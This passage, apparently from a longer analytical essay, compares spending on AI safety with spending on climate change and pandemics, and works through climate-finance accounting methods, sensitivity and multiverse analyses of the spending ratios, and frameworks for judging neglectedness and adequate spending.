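Much of the investment would also have happened in some form without climate change, because people need electricity, cars and heating anyway. Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million, and a gas plant that would supply the same power costs $80 million to build and $30 million to fuel. The solar farm is $10 million cheaper, so its extra cost as a climate measure is negative. The lifetime cost of electricity from solar panels fell by around 90 percent between 2010 and 2024, and Abraham and colleagues report that most new large renewable plants are now cheaper than new fossil-fuel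 ones.

Someone asking how much of the world economy is moving to low-carbon equipment still needs the solar farm's full cost, because the whole installation replaces the gas plant. Many projects are profitable only because of subsidies or carbon prices. A count of what societies give up to limit warming would include those payments and leave out the rest of the investment.

The full cost of $2,008 billion is a poor guide to neglectedness, however, and a donor who looked only at that figure might conclude that nothing useful was left to fund. Nearly 95 percent of the money for cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings, where many technologies are mature and have reliable revenue. Heavy industry, farming, forestry and waste receive small and unstable shares, although they could cut emissions a great deal. Abraham and colleagues recommend moving public money from the first group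 towards the second.

If AI safety spending were counted the way CPI counts climate spending, it would include the full price of every product that was less dangerous than the one it replaced. If a hospital chose a chatbot with stronger safeguards than its old one, the entire subscription would count. So would the money that investors put into AI security start-ups, and the roughly $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised. Arguably, so would the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, because its customers might otherwise have bought a riskier model. Under the IEA's approach, only the additional cost of safety would count, such as what OpenAI spends on monitoring.

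Few people would accept the first version, and the difficulty of measuring safety is a better reason to reject it than its size. Engineers can measure the emissions of an electric car and a petrol car, whatever the makers intended, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how much less dangerous one AI model is than another. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked general capability. An AI total of this kind would therefore depend on sellers' claims that their products were safer.

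### Public money

Removing private finance leaves about $762 billion of public money in CPI's total for 2024. Around $565 billion of that stayed in the country that provided it, and $197 billion went to other countries.

"Public" covers more than taxpayers' money. State-owned banks provided $172 billion and state-owned companies $157 billion, and 72 percent of this combined total came from China. A state-owned power company that builds a wind farm and sells the electricity is making much the same kind of investment as a private company would. Governments themselves provided only $140 billion, and development banks and funds provided most of the remaining public money, often as loans.

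Counting only grants gives another low figure, $134 billion in 2024, which is less than 7 percent of the total. Of the money CPI counts, this is the most like AI safety grants, because recipients don't have to repay it. But the climate grants pay for building things as well as for research and policy, while most AI safety grants pay for people's time.

### Rio markers and aid to poorer countries

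In 2009, developed countries promised to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. They later extended the goal to 2025. The OECD tracks the official totals, and its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024.

Much of the aid behind these totals has several purposes. A new irrigation system might help farmers cope with drought, raise their incomes and improve a region's food supply. Donors therefore score each project from 0 to 2 on each of two climate aims, cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. These scores are called Rio markers. A project gets a 2 if the aim is a principal one, a 1 if it is significant but secondary, and a 0 if it isn't an aim.

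The markers describe a project's aims but don't fix how much of its cost to count. Many donors choose a percentage for each marker when they report to the United Nations. These range from 85 to 100 percent for projects marked 2 and from 30 to 100 percent for projects marked 1, with Canada and New Zealand using 30. If climate is a significant aim of a $100 million irrigation project, one donor could report $30 million and another the full $100 million, both within the rules.

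The label for a principal aim is close to the main-purpose rule, and the percentage counted for a significant aim is an attribution share. AI safety funders could adopt the same labels, but the climate record suggests that their totals wouldn't be comparable unless they also agreed on the percentages.

Donors also decide which label each project deserves. In *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, a methodology note for the charity Oxfam, Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026) argue that donors have long been too generous with both the labels and the percentages. One of the four studies they cite, by Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022), used machine learning to recount aid projects. Because one program applies the same test to every donor's projects, a country can't raise its total by labelling generously. But the program still needs a definition of climate finance, and the two studies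 that sorted AI papers with language models show how much the definition can change the result. A program that relies on written descriptions would also miss projects whose descriptions leave out the climate aim, and could accept projects that mention the climate only for show.

### The OECD's total and Oxfam's

Kowalzig and colleagues recalculated the official climate finance total for 2024 and got between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion, at most a third of the OECD's $136.7 billion. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* rounds the difference, which is between $92 billion and $104 billion.

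The official figure in the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* combines money from national aid agencies and development banks, the developed countries' share of what international banks and funds provide, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. It is much narrower than CPI's total because it leaves out what developing countries spend on themselves or give each other, as well as private investment that public finance didn't directly attract.

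The OECD separately calculates how much of an international development bank's climate finance to credit to developed countries, based on who funds the bank. Development banks provided $71.3 billion of climate finance in 2024, and the OECD credited $50.5 billion of it to developed countries. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same dollar for two groups of countries. The same method could divide the budget of the UK's Alignment Project among its backers if anyone published how much each contributed.

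The OECD counts loans at their face value. Kowalzig and colleagues count only the part that the lender effectively gives away, known as the grant equivalent:

grant element = 1 − (present value of expected repayments ÷ amount lent)

grant equivalent = climate-related amount × grant element

Present value is what future payments are worth today, after allowing for the lender's own borrowing costs and the risk that the borrower won't repay. If a government lends $100 million and the repayments are worth $66 million today, the grant equivalent is the $34 million difference, and the grant element is 34 percent. Kowalzig and colleagues calculated about the same average grant element for governments' cheap loans in 2024.

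The discount for climate relevance applies as well. Suppose the $100 million loan pays for the irrigation project, with climate as a significant aim. Kowalzig and colleagues would count 30 percent of it in their low estimate and at most 50 percent in their high one, then multiply by the grant element. The result is between $10 million and $17 million, while a donor that reports such projects in full would claim $100 million.

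| Source of finance, 2024 | Official total | Oxfam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| National aid agencies and development banks | $43.9 billion | $18.9 billion to $28.0 billion |
| International development banks | $50.5 billion | $9.9 billion to $11.3 billion |
| Climate funds and other international bodies | $7.2 billion | $4.0 billion to $5.4 billion |
| Export credits | $4.6 billion | $0 |
| Private investment attracted by public money | $30.6 billion | $0 |
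| Total | $136.7 billion | $32.7 billion to $44.7 billion |

Most of the gap comes from loans and private money, and much less from disputes about what counts as climate work. Kowalzig and colleagues didn't discount the international development banks' projects for climate relevance, yet their figure for these banks is about a fifth of the official one. Some of the banks' loans have a negative grant element. For the European Investment Bank's ordinary loans in 2024 it was −20.5 percent, meaning the bank could expect to gain about $20 on every $100 it lent, after accounting for its borrowing costs and the risk of default.

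The choice of discount rate matters less. Kowalzig and colleagues think the OECD's standard method of valuing loans is too generous to donors, but using it gives $36.6 billion to $49.3 billion, only $4 billion to $5 billion above their own range. The two methods used to differ more, but market interest rates have since risen towards the OECD's fixed rates. Lending on the same terms therefore costs a donor more now, and earns it more credit under Kowalzig and colleagues' method, even if the borrower pays the same amount as before.

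Oxfam campaigns for rich countries to give more grants, and its method suits that cause. Counting guarantees, equity and export credits as zero probably understates the effort of a government that accepts a real risk of loss, and Kowalzig and colleagues acknowledge that public equity can be crucial in attracting other money. They also accept that the official figures follow the rules developed countries agreed for the $100 billion goal. They object that those rules reward a country for lending when a grant would help more.

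Oxfam's total is the better match for a comparison with AI safety grants, because both would measure money that the giver doesn't expect back. The OECD's total is more useful for estimating how much money reaches climate projects in poorer countries. Neither total includes what rich countries spend on climate at home.

### Research and other federal programmes in the United States

Climate research is hard to separate from other climate spending, because governments often report both in one sum. In 2017, the White House budget office reported $13.2 billion of federal climate funding across 19 agencies. The sum included research on nuclear energy, which the government might have funded even without climate change.

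The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked how much of this money went to programmes dedicated to climate change. GAO's *Climate Change* (2018) covers six agencies that accounted for 89 percent of the reported funding. The auditors looked for each programme's primary purpose in the agencies' budget justifications, which explain their plans to Congress. Addressing climate change was the primary purpose of only 18 of the 533 programmes, and those 18 received about 6 percent of the six agencies' reported climate funding.

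The six agencies' share of the total was about $11.7 billion, of which the dedicated programmes accounted for roughly $700 million. The main-purpose rule would cut the agencies' reported total to about a seventeenth. If half of the money for the other programmes counted as climate spending, the total would be about $6.2 billion. The 2017 figures are also proposed budget authority, meaning the permission to spend that the administration requested, so they don't show what the agencies paid out.

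The budget office counted programmes that had something to do with climate change, while the GAO auditors looked for those that existed because of it. The GAO finding therefore doesn't mean that the other 94 percent was wasted or mislabelled. A nuclear research programme could cut emissions more than all 18 dedicated programmes combined, even if its managers cared mostly about energy supply.

GAO had already criticised the figures in 2006, when its review of the reports for 1993 to 2004 found that new accounts had appeared in the technology category without explanation. GAO therefore couldn't tell whether spending had increased or only the definition had changed. In 2011, it concluded from a questionnaire that agencies didn't consistently interpret the methods for defining and reporting climate funding. By then, the US government had published climate totals for almost two decades without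 a settled definition of what counted.

Private gifts also pay for climate research, and they are as hard to assign to a year as AI grants. In 2022, the family of the investor John Doerr announced a gift of about $1 billion that supports climate research at Stanford University. The gift would add about $100 million a year if it were spread over ten years, but if it were all counted in 2022, it would be larger than the $700 million that the 18 dedicated federal programmes shared in 2017.

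### Climate philanthropy

The ClimateWorks Foundation, an American organisation that advises climate donors and makes grants, estimates each year how much charitable giving goes to cutting emissions. According to its *Funding trends 2026* (2026), foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024, about 2.1 percent of all charitable giving worldwide.

Foundations account for $6 billion of this, ClimateWorks president Helen Mountford says in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*. Individual donors must have given the other $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion. The range is wide because countries have different tax reporting rules and many publish little about individual gifts. People use "climate philanthropy" for both the foundation figure and the total, so one writer's number can be three times another's for the same year.

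The $6 billion figure is the better one to compare with Manifund's list of AI safety funders, which consists mostly of foundations, advisers and grant programmes. It still combines commitments of different lengths. In 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation committed $1 billion to climate work over five years, and in 2024 Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $200 million over three years.

*Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier edition of the ClimateWorks report, breaks down foundations' climate giving. Between 2019 and 2023, clean electricity, forests, and food and farming received the most foundation money. Foundations also spent about $380 million a year on public engagement, such as organising local campaigns, and about $295 million on governance, diplomacy and legal work. Together these made up roughly a fifth of all their giving for cutting emissions. Much of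 this work tries to change laws and opinions, so the closest AI equivalent is policy work and advocacy.

ClimateWorks counts adaptation separately. Foundations gave at least $600 million for it in 2023, and Holder's *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m* reports a record $870 million for what appears to be 2024. Adding adaptation would raise foundation giving for that year from $6 billion to almost $7 billion. A comparable AI count would then need to include money for coping with AI's effects, such as the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants.

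### Money aimed at extreme warming

A narrow count would cover work such as research on how to avert warming of more than 6°C, but none of the totals above separates it out. Esmaeili and colleagues sort foundation grants into 15 categories, including carbon dioxide removal and methane, but none is for extreme warming. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which focuses on catastrophic risks, recommended at most $292,000 for extreme warming and every other catastrophic risk outside AI and biology combined. A count based on aims might find only a few million dollars, while a count based on effects could include most of the $1,907 billion spent on cutting emissions, because each solar farm that replaces a coal plant makes extreme warming slightly less likely. AI spending can also be counted either way, since ordinary work on making models reliable may reduce the risk of catastrophe. But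 avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever the reason, whereas nobody has shown that a reliable chatbot makes a future superintelligence any safer.

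## How far the ratio moves: a worked calculation

The totals for AI, pandemics and climate change can produce a ratio of pandemic to AI safety spending of 400 to 1, or one that puts AI safety ahead. The arithmetic is simple, so a reader who disagrees with a number can replace it and recalculate.

### Building the AI totals

No published AI total fits the narrow, middle or wide count exactly, so each has to come from parts.

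| Input | Yearly amount | Year | Section that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants on the list kept by Manifund | $566 million | 2025 | Adding up grants and public budgets |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | $224 million | 2026 | Estimating what AI companies spend |
| Safety computing at Anthropic | $140 million | 2025 | Estimating what AI companies spend |
| Academic research, high estimate | $64 million | Around 2023 | Adding up grants and public budgets |
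| UK taskforce money, spread over five years | $25 million | 2023 to 2027 | Adding up grants and public budgets |
| Trust and safety at Meta and TikTok | $7 billion | 2023 and 2025 | Which activities count |

The narrow count here is the grants alone, $566 million. The middle count adds the next four rows:

566 + 224 + 140 + 64 + 25 = $1,019 million, or about $1.02 billion

The wide count adds the $7 billion for trust and safety, which makes $8.02 billion.

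Putting the companies' research in the middle count is a judgment call. Some of it is surely meant to prevent a catastrophe, but the companies don't publish how much. Moving all of it to the narrow count would raise that count from $566 million to $930 million.

The staff figure counts each person at twice their pay. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* bases that multiple on the tax returns of two non-profit research organisations, where total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. Using 1.6 or 3.3 instead would make the staff cost $179 million or $369 million.

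The wide total is the least reliable. It includes moderation at Meta and TikTok, most of which probably has little to do with AI, and leaves out every other platform and all spending on security and legal compliance.

### Matched and mismatched ratios

The pandemic and climate figures are easier to assemble but involve compromises. For the middle count, the closest pandemic figure is the estimate of around $10 billion a year for preparedness, and the closest climate figure is the $134 billion of grants, though the climate match is loose.

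Nobody has published a narrow count for pandemics. The $1.64 billion that the American government proposed for biosecurity in 2017 can serve as a rough upper limit, though other governments also pay for biosecurity. It includes a lot of work on anthrax and other agents that couldn't end civilisation. The narrow climate cell is empty because none of the published totals separates out work on extreme warming.

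In the table, "good" marks an organisation's own total for a single year, "rough" marks a figure that mixes years or depends on assumptions, and "poor" marks a figure that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Count | AI | Pandemics | Climate | Pandemics ÷ AI | Climate ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $566 million (2025, rough) | At most $1.64 billion (2017, poor) | No figure | At most 2.9 | No figure |
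| Middle | $1.02 billion (mostly 2025, rough) | $10 billion (no single year, rough) | $134 billion (2024, good) | 9.8 | 131 |
| Wide | $8.02 billion (2023 to 2026, poor) | $230 billion (2022, good) | $2,008 billion (2024, good) | 29 | 250 |

These pairs match in boundary but not fully in year or payer. Mismatched boundaries give much more extreme ratios. Dividing the wide pandemic total by the narrow AI total gives 230 ÷ 0.566, or about 406 to 1, and the same calculation for climate gives about 3,550 to 1.

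Dividing the narrow pandemic total by the wide AI total reverses the mismatch and gives a ratio of at most 1.64 ÷ 8.02, or 0.2, so AI safety would receive at least about five times as much as pandemics. The ratios from the two mismatches differ by a factor of about 2,000, or 3.3 powers of ten.

A determined person could push the ratio even further. In the available figures, the only pandemic funding that clearly passes the narrow test is the $1.4 million treaty budget and at least $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. With $3.7 million as the narrow pandemic total, AI safety would receive about 2,200 times as much as pandemics, and the spread would grow to 5.9 powers of ten. But $3.7 million is a minimum, because it leaves out Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants.

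The reverse mismatch can't be calculated for climate because there is no figure for narrow climate spending. AI spending would be larger if that figure were below $8.02 billion. If work aimed at extreme warming came to $10 million a year, the climate-to-AI ratio would be about 0.0012, and the two mismatched ratios would differ by about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

### Which choice moves the ratio most

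Logarithms make it possible to compare the choices on one scale. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Dividing two numbers is the same as subtracting their logarithms:

log(ratio) = log(comparator spending) − log(AI spending)

The middle pandemic ratio of 9.8 has a base-10 logarithm of 0.99. Switching from the middle to the narrow AI count divides AI spending by 1.8, which adds 0.26 to the logarithm. Switching from the middle to the wide pandemic count multiplies pandemic spending by 23, which adds 1.36. The sum is 2.61, and 10 to the power of 2.61 is about 406, the same mismatched ratio as before.

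Each row of the next table changes one of the choices behind the middle pandemic ratio and keeps the rest the same. The last column is the difference between the logarithms of the original and changed ratios.

| Choice | Settings compared | Ratio | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary for pandemics | Narrow limit or wide | 1.6 or 226 | 2.15 |
| Boundary for AI | Wide or narrow | 1.2 or 18 | 1.15 |
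| Estimate used for the middle pandemic count | $10 billion, or the $113 billion for 2016 that includes response | 9.8 or 111 | 1.05 |
| Year of the AI grants | 2026 ($1.85 billion expected) or 2024 ($111 million) | 4.3 or 18 | 0.61 |
| Safe Superintelligence | All of an assumed $2 billion a year, or none | 3.3 or 9.8 | 0.47 |
| Cost of staff compared with pay | 3.3 times or 1.6 times | 8.6 or 10.3 | 0.08 |
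| Share of Anthropic's computing used for research | 68 percent or 25 percent | 9.4 or 10.5 | 0.05 |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants | Commitments or estimated payments | 9.8 or 10.8 | 0.04 |

The ratio depends most on what counts as pandemic spending. The accounting questions at the bottom of the table take the most work to answer, but together they change the ratio by less than a factor of 1.6. Someone with a day to improve the comparison should start with the definition of pandemic spending, and only then look at how Anthropic uses its chips.

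For climate, counting the full $2,008 billion instead of only grants multiplies the ratio by 15, or 1.18 powers of ten. Using the International Energy Agency's total instead barely changes the result.

The ranking could change with a different starting point. In logarithms, the effects of the AI side and the pandemic side add exactly, because the ratio divides one total by the other. Within the AI total, the parts are dollar amounts that add together, so the effect of changing one part depends on the size of the rest. Replacing the 2024 grants with the 2026 grants multiplies the narrow AI count by 17, the middle count by 4 and the wide count by only 1.2, which are increases of 1.22, 0.61 and 0.09 in base-10 logarithms.

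Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, warn against relying on a table like this one, which changes one input at a time. This method measures an input's effect reliably only if the model is linear, meaning each input has the same effect whatever the others are. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent did not properly explore the combinations of inputs.

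They illustrate the problem with a cube that has one dimension for each of three inputs. Starting at the centre and changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme at once. All of those points lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills about 0.25% of the space. The most extreme spending ratios are at the corners, such as the one that combines old AI grants, a narrow AI count and a wide pandemic count.

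### Running every combination

The remedy is to calculate and publish the result for every defensible combination of choices. Psychologists developed this approach because researchers analysing an experiment make many small decisions that could reasonably have been made differently, but usually report the result of only one combination. Steegen et al. (2016) call the full set of results a multiverse.

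Their example is a study of 275 women. Single women reported less religious feeling on the fertile days of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships reported more. The result was statistically significant, meaning it would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no real effect. But the original researchers had to choose which days counted as fertile, how to predict a woman's next period, who counted as single, and whom to exclude for an irregular cycle or uncertain dates.

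Steegen et al. listed the alternatives, mostly from the same research group's other papers, and found 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. They dropped 60 with contradictory choices, such as excluding women by one measure of cycle length while using another to predict their next period. Of the remaining 120, only seven gave a significant result.

A second study had 502 women, and 42 percent of its 210 consistent combinations gave a significant link with religiosity. Much of the variation came from the choice of how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". A clearer question would have removed that choice and cut the first study's 120 combinations to 40. The method therefore shows which improvement in measurement would remove the most uncertainty.

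Specification curve analysis is a similar method. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) recommends identifying every analysis that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then graphing the results. Each result usually appears directly above the choices that produced it, so a reader can see whether the high results share a choice. A third step tests whether the results as a whole are more extreme than they would be if there were no effect, but it doesn't apply here because spending totals are not measurements from a random sample.

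A small version of the calculation for pandemics varies the boundary for AI, the boundary for pandemics and the year of AI grants, with three options for each. The other AI inputs stay fixed. The resulting 27 ratios of pandemic to AI safety spending run from 0.18 (wide AI with 2026 grants against narrow pandemics) to about 2,070 (narrow AI with 2024 grants against wide pandemics), a spread of 4.1 powers of ten.

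Eighteen of the 27 combinations use different boundaries for the two risks. Dropping them leaves the nine in the pandemic columns below and reduces the spread to 1.5 powers of ten. The climate columns use the same AI totals.

| AI grants | Pandemics, narrow (at most) | Pandemics, middle | Pandemics, wide | Climate, middle | Climate, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: $111 million | 15 | 18 | 30 | 238 | 265 |
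| 2025: $566 million | 2.9 | 9.8 | 29 | 131 | 250 |
| 2026: $1.85 billion expected | 0.9 | 4.3 | 25 | 58 | 216 |

The 27 combinations also allow a ranking that doesn't depend on a starting point. The measure, which Saltelli and colleagues describe, is the share of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that would disappear on average if one choice were settled:

share = variance of the average log ratio across a choice's settings ÷ variance of all the log ratios

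For the pandemic boundary, the logarithms of 1.64, 10 and 230 are 0.21, 1 and 2.36, and their variance is 0.79. The variance of all 27 log ratios is 1.16, so the pandemic boundary accounts for 68 percent of it. The AI boundary accounts for 23 percent, the year of the grants for 6 percent, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 3 percent. Replacing the narrow pandemic limit with the $3.7 million floor would raise the pandemic boundary's share to 92 percent.

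### How a multiverse can mislead

Those shares treat all the settings of a choice as equally good, which critics of the method dispute. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show how quickly poor alternatives multiply. Five choices with two options each produce 32 combinations. If one option is clearly better every time, only one combination, or 3 percent, uses the better option throughout. With three options each, the figure is 0.4 percent. The sound result could then be hard to find among hundreds of unsound ones, and the median of them all would mean very little.

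Using Ord's range for 2020 would artificially widen a spending comparison in this way. Dividing the climate total for 2024 by his lower figure of $10 million gives about 200,000 to 1, which extends the top of the climate range by another 1.75 powers of ten. Each number is defensible for its own year, but combining them is misleading because AI safety funding grew enormously in between. Ratios that mix boundaries are a milder case, and including them in the published range makes the comparison look more uncertain than it is.

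Removing too many combinations is also a risk. Steegen et al. admit that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective, and a campaigner could remove every combination that gives an unwelcome ratio. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, therefore recommend recording each excluded combination and why it was excluded, and ideally registering the list before calculating anything. They also distinguish options that are defensible on their own from equivalent options, which measure the same thing. The full cost of the world's solar farms and the gift element of climate loans to poorer countries are both defensible, but they aren't equivalent, so averaging them would make no sense.

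Pandemic spending is larger than AI safety spending in 22 of the 27 combinations, but this doesn't make it 81 percent likely that pandemics receive more. Short and colleagues stress that a result doesn't become more likely to be true because more combinations produce it. Adding two more years of old AI grants to the list would raise the 81 percent figure without adding any information about pandemic spending.

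Similar results don't always mean that a conclusion is robust, because different combinations can share most of their data. The wide pandemic ratios of 30, 29 and 25 are similar only because the same $7 billion from Meta and TikTok makes up most of the AI total in all three. If only 1 percent of that money concerned harm from AI, the 2025 ratio would be 211 instead of 29.

### What holds and what reverses

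Climate spending is at least 58 times AI safety spending in every matched cell that has figures. It is also larger when the payers and year both match. Foundations gave about $6 billion to cut emissions in 2024, which is 54 times the $111 million of AI safety grants counted for that year. Using Coefficient Giving's own, higher figure for its 2024 grants lowers the ratio to 28. The ratio comes close to 3 only when the 2024 climate figure is compared with the AI safety grants expected for 2026.

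Pandemic spending is also larger in all six middle and wide cells, by a factor of 4 to 30. An old ratio can mislead, because the middle figure falls from 18 to 4.3 when the calculation uses AI grants from 2026 instead of 2024. Using the $113 billion that includes response, rather than the $10 billion for preparedness, would raise the 4.3 ratio to 49.

Under the narrow definition, either pandemics or AI safety could receive more. With the 2025 grants, pandemics would receive more only if at least 35 percent of the American biosecurity line met the narrow test (566 ÷ 1,640), or if other funders made up the difference. With the 2024 grants, 7 percent would be enough. With the 2026 grants, the whole line would not be enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which applies one set of priorities to both risks, gave about 11 times as much to AI as to biological risks in 2025. But it is one fund,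 and its founder cares particularly about AI, so its split is weak evidence of how governments divide their spending.

An official breakdown of the American biosecurity budget would do more to settle the narrow comparison than any further work on AI grants, provided it separated work on pathogens that could spread worldwide from everything else. For climate, even a rough total for research on extreme warming would fill an empty cell. The same fund's 2025 split, at least 100 to 1 in favour of AI over catastrophic risks outside biology, suggests that AI spending would exceed that total too.

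## Which count answers which question

Narrow and wide counts of AI safety spending measure different things, so a narrow count isn't more accurate than a wide one. What to include depends on the decision someone has to make. A donor choosing between causes, a government reviewing its defences and a critic judging a company each need a different total.

### Where an extra dollar does most

A donor wants to know what their money would add to the money already there. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the answer into three factors:

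good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

80,000 Hours calls these factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. It assesses neglectedness by how many people or dollars already go to the problem. For example, an extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase for a field that has $100 million but 0.1 percent for one that has $1 billion.

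Because people take the best opportunities first, 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish, most likely logarithmically, which means that each 1 percent increase in resources brings about the same benefit however large the field already is. If B is the total benefit, R is the resources and k is a constant:

B = k × ln(R) + constant, so an extra dollar adds about k ÷ R

Suppose a 1 percent increase in a field's spending produces benefits worth $10 million. If the field spends $100 million, that increase costs $1 million, and each extra dollar does $10 of good. If the field spends $1 billion, the same increase costs $10 million, and each extra dollar does $1 of good. A tenfold error in estimating existing spending therefore causes a tenfold error in the estimated value of a donor's dollar.

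The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expects them in any area with many dissimilar problems. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially, which fits a logarithmic curve. But he expects the pattern to fail at the start and end of a field, and one study he cites found a square-root curve in young fields. AI safety may be young enough for a square-root curve to apply, in which case a tenfold error in the spending estimate would change the value of an extra dollar only about threefold.

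### Discounting indirect and weaker work

A donor also has to decide whether to count work that helps by accident. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and usually leaves it out, because the solvability estimate can correct for the omission. Suppose the field in the example has $100 million of direct spending and $900 million of indirect spending that is just as useful. Adding 1 percent to the whole field's spending costs $10 million and does $10 million of good. Adding 1 percent to direct spending costs $1 million and does $1 million of good. Both methods give $1 of good per dollar. Combining the $10 million benefit from the whole field with the $100 million total for direct spending would wrongly give $10 of good per dollar.

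The alternative is to count every kind of work at a discount, weighting each dollar by the number of dollars of direct work that would do as much good. The weights below are only illustrative, and the amounts come from the 2025 version of the wide AI count.

| Spending | Yearly amount | Weight | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants | $566 million | 1 | $566 million |
| Company safety staff and computing | $364 million | 0.5 | $182 million |
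| Academic research and UK taskforce | $89 million | 0.5 | $45 million |
| Trust and safety at Meta and TikTok | $7,000 million | 0.01 | $70 million |
| Total | $8,019 million | | $863 million |

Counting the same spending at full weight would make an extra dollar look about one-ninth as valuable, mostly because a dollar spent removing scam adverts would count as much as a dollar spent on alignment research.

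One way to choose a weight is to multiply relevance by quality. If a tenth of a moderation budget concerned AI, and that tenth did a tenth as much good per dollar as direct research, the budget's weight would be 0.01. Experts can also set weights by judgment, as they do for mixed health programmes in the World Bank's survey of health security spending. Neither method is precise, and the weight on the largest item, trust and safety, matters most. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 would increase the total to about $1.49 billion and cut the value of an extra dollar by 42 percent.

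Rounding small weights down to zero can also be a mistake. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, where little research targets the problem directly and most progress has probably come from ordinary biomedical research. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observed that many people working on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. Anyone who agrees with such an accusation about a particular project should give that project a negative weight.

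80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does beside global health. Comparing a narrow count of AI safety spending with a broad count of pandemic spending gives AI safety this advantage. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that donors should measure how neglected each solution is, which would let research on extreme warming qualify as neglected even though climate change as a whole receives $2 trillion.

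Some uses of "neglected" don't depend on a spending count. Oesterheld's *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2020) lists three definitions, including one based on caring about a cause much more than society does. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* argues that someone who values an outcome ten times as much as society does should expect funding it to do about ten times as much good by their own values. The argument covers only opportunities that society is nearly willing to fund, since a project that everyone else rejected may be bad.

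### Whether total effort is adequate

A government asking whether its country is safe enough has less reason to care who pays for protection or why. If a company secures its model weights to protect its profits, that security still makes theft harder. Leaving it out of the count would exaggerate the shortfall and might lead officials to pay for protection that already exists.

Compliance spending belongs in this count for a similar reason. Suppose a government spends $50 million a year testing AI systems, then closes the programme and makes companies pay for the same tests. Public spending on testing falls to zero, but the country is as well protected as before. Spending on security, compliance and companies' own research should therefore count to the extent that it reduces the risk in question. Legal fees for avoiding the rules should not count.

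Officials then need a benchmark for how much spending is enough. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer it to arguments based on the value of all future generations, which they say would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today and so can't guide a democratic government.

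Charles Jones makes a calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His basic formula, where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, is:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

He uses 0.01 for effectiveness, meaning that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its size. The risk is 1 percent. The value of life is 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so s is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

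His full model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. At the baseline settings, unlimited spending would cut the 1 percent risk only to 0.5 percent, and spending a whole year's GDP would cut it to 0.75 percent. The model's best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million runs with other settings, the best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

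A reader of the forum post about Jones's paper asked how much each dollar reduces risk. Jones assumes a value because nobody has measured it, and it can't be calculated from a spending total.

Jones's Covid benchmark, 4 percent of GDP lost in response to a 0.3 percent mortality risk, uses the mortality rate after people had taken precautions. If the rate would otherwise have been 0.6 percent, Americans gave up half as much output for each point of risk as the comparison suggests. He also concedes that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier paper he co-wrote estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

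The model's result is a better benchmark, but Jones gives no figure for current AI safety spending to compare with it. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, divides McAleese's count for 2024, a little over $100 million, by 1 percent of American GDP, about $300 billion, and gets 0.03 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures cover different things. McAleese's count is worldwide and consists mainly of grants, while in the column Jones's $300 billion would also pay for diplomats and computing.

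The forum post also wrongly puts 1 to 8 percent of GDP at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. If 1 percent is $290 billion, 8 percent is $2.3 trillion.

The next table compares several counts of AI safety spending with three of Jones's figures. The lowest of his figures, a third of 1 percent of GDP, comes from his August 2025 slides, where he describes it as straightforward to justify.

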